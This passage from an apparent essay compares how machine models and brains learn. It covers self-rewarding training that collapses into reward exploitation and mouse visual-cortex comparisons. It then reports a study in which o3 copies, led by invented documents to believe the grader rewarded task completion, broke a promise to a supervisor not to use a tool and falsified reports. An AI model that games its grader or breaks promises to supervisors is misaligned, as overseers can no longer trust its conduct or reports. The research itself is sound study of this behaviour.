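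- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that checking answers with an outside tool can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to links between problems. It cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. Suppose that training makes a model slightly more likely to answer "0" to everything. If this tendency spreads, all its attempts at every question will eventually agree, and it will earn the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong. In the paper's experiments, removing the direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back.

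*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) addresses the opposite question, when majority votes can replace correct answers, by examining whether the errors across a batch of problems have something in common. Suppose 100 wrong votes each push a weight up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the net change will typically be around 10. If 65 push up and 35 push down, it is 30. Many wrong votes may therefore do little harm if they don't tend to push in the same direction.

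People can also improve without feedback when they are right often enough. But the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, so their success doesn't show that a learner could start from self-evaluation alone. The smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained went from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on school mathematics, largely because it stopped producing repetitive text. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also notes that models sometimes improve with meaningless rewards, or because they had already seen the test questions. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that the self-generated reward contained useful information.

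Karpathy thinks people can collapse too. A model asked ten times for its thoughts on the same chapter gives much the same answer each time, he says, and training on those answers makes it worse. He says adults also come back to the same thoughts, while children still say surprising things, and he recommends talking to other people as a source of variety. But adults might repeat themselves because they have found what works or have less new to learn. A better parallel is the experiment with covered scratch cards, where people grew more confident in their choices without choosing any better.

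### What similar representations show

Researchers also compare what networks and brains have learned. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested how well different networks could predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice as the mice looked at 118 photographs. They used half the photographs to work out how each network's units corresponded to neurons, and the other half to test the predictions.

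The best networks had a self-supervised objective. One version trains a network to match altered copies of the same photograph and distinguish them from other photographs, without naming what they show. AlexNet, a fairly shallow network, scored 41.3 per cent with this objective, compared with 37.3 per cent when it learned from category labels. This makes sense, since mice don't learn from labels. The self-supervised network was also better at guiding a virtual rodent to rewards.

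Changing the network's design made about as much difference as changing the objective, since a deeper network called VGG16 scored 33.2 per cent with labels. Untrained networks of other designs scored about 33 per cent. Not every self-supervised objective beat labels. Networks that learned to estimate depth, for example, did worse than networks of the same design trained with labels. Earlier work in primates had found self-supervised objectives and labels about equally good.

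These comparisons concern what a system has learned, not the rule it learned by. Engineers trained the networks by gradient descent, but a cortex with a different rule might have developed similar responses, just as Oja's rule and predictive coding can produce the same weights. The match with self-supervised networks fits well with the finding by Zhong and colleagues that the visual cortex of mice changes through exposure alone, but it is weak evidence that the mouse's brain calculates the network's loss.

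### From training on a score to pursuing it

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a system trained on a score will want a high score. In one well-known case, a program received rewards for collecting a coin that always lay to the right, and it learned to run right instead of going to the coin. A learner can also receive high rewards for years without representing reward at all, because training only strengthens whatever happened to lead to reward.

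In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models take the score into account. The grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training, is supposed to reward what the developers want. A model that does what its developers want will therefore usually behave the same way as one that does what the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

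Researchers made pairs of copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. One copy in each pair learned from thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other learned from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The grader's criteria had to conflict with the leaders' wishes because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might infer that people wanted the same thing.

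In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when models could falsify a report. They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, models increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users or company leaders, though the increase was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. The balance between users and leaders changed little.

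Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests were also more sensitive to beliefs about the grader than the original models were. In one such model, these beliefs changed the choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In another, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that training on a score can produce a model that pursues it. But training on a score isn't enough by itself, because the early and late versions of o3 were both trained on scores and the early one was much less sensitive to them. The evidence that this sensitivity increased during ordinary training also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

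People don't always pursue the rewards that could train them either. Someone who has never tried heroin may believe it would feel better than anything they have felt and still refuse it. A reward strengthens what a person did before receiving it, so a reward they never receive can't strengthen anything. Earlier rewards may have taught them to care about their health or family, which now keeps them away from the drug. Even if dopamine carries a computed score, people don't necessarily want as much dopamine as possible.

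Some people do pursue a score, such as students who pay more attention to the examiner's preferences than to the subject. A teacher could test for this much as Højmark and colleagues did. She could tell one group that the examiner likes long answers but that she prefers short ones, and tell another group the reverse. In both groups, students who mainly wanted marks would follow the examiner's preference, and those who mainly wanted to please their teacher would follow hers.
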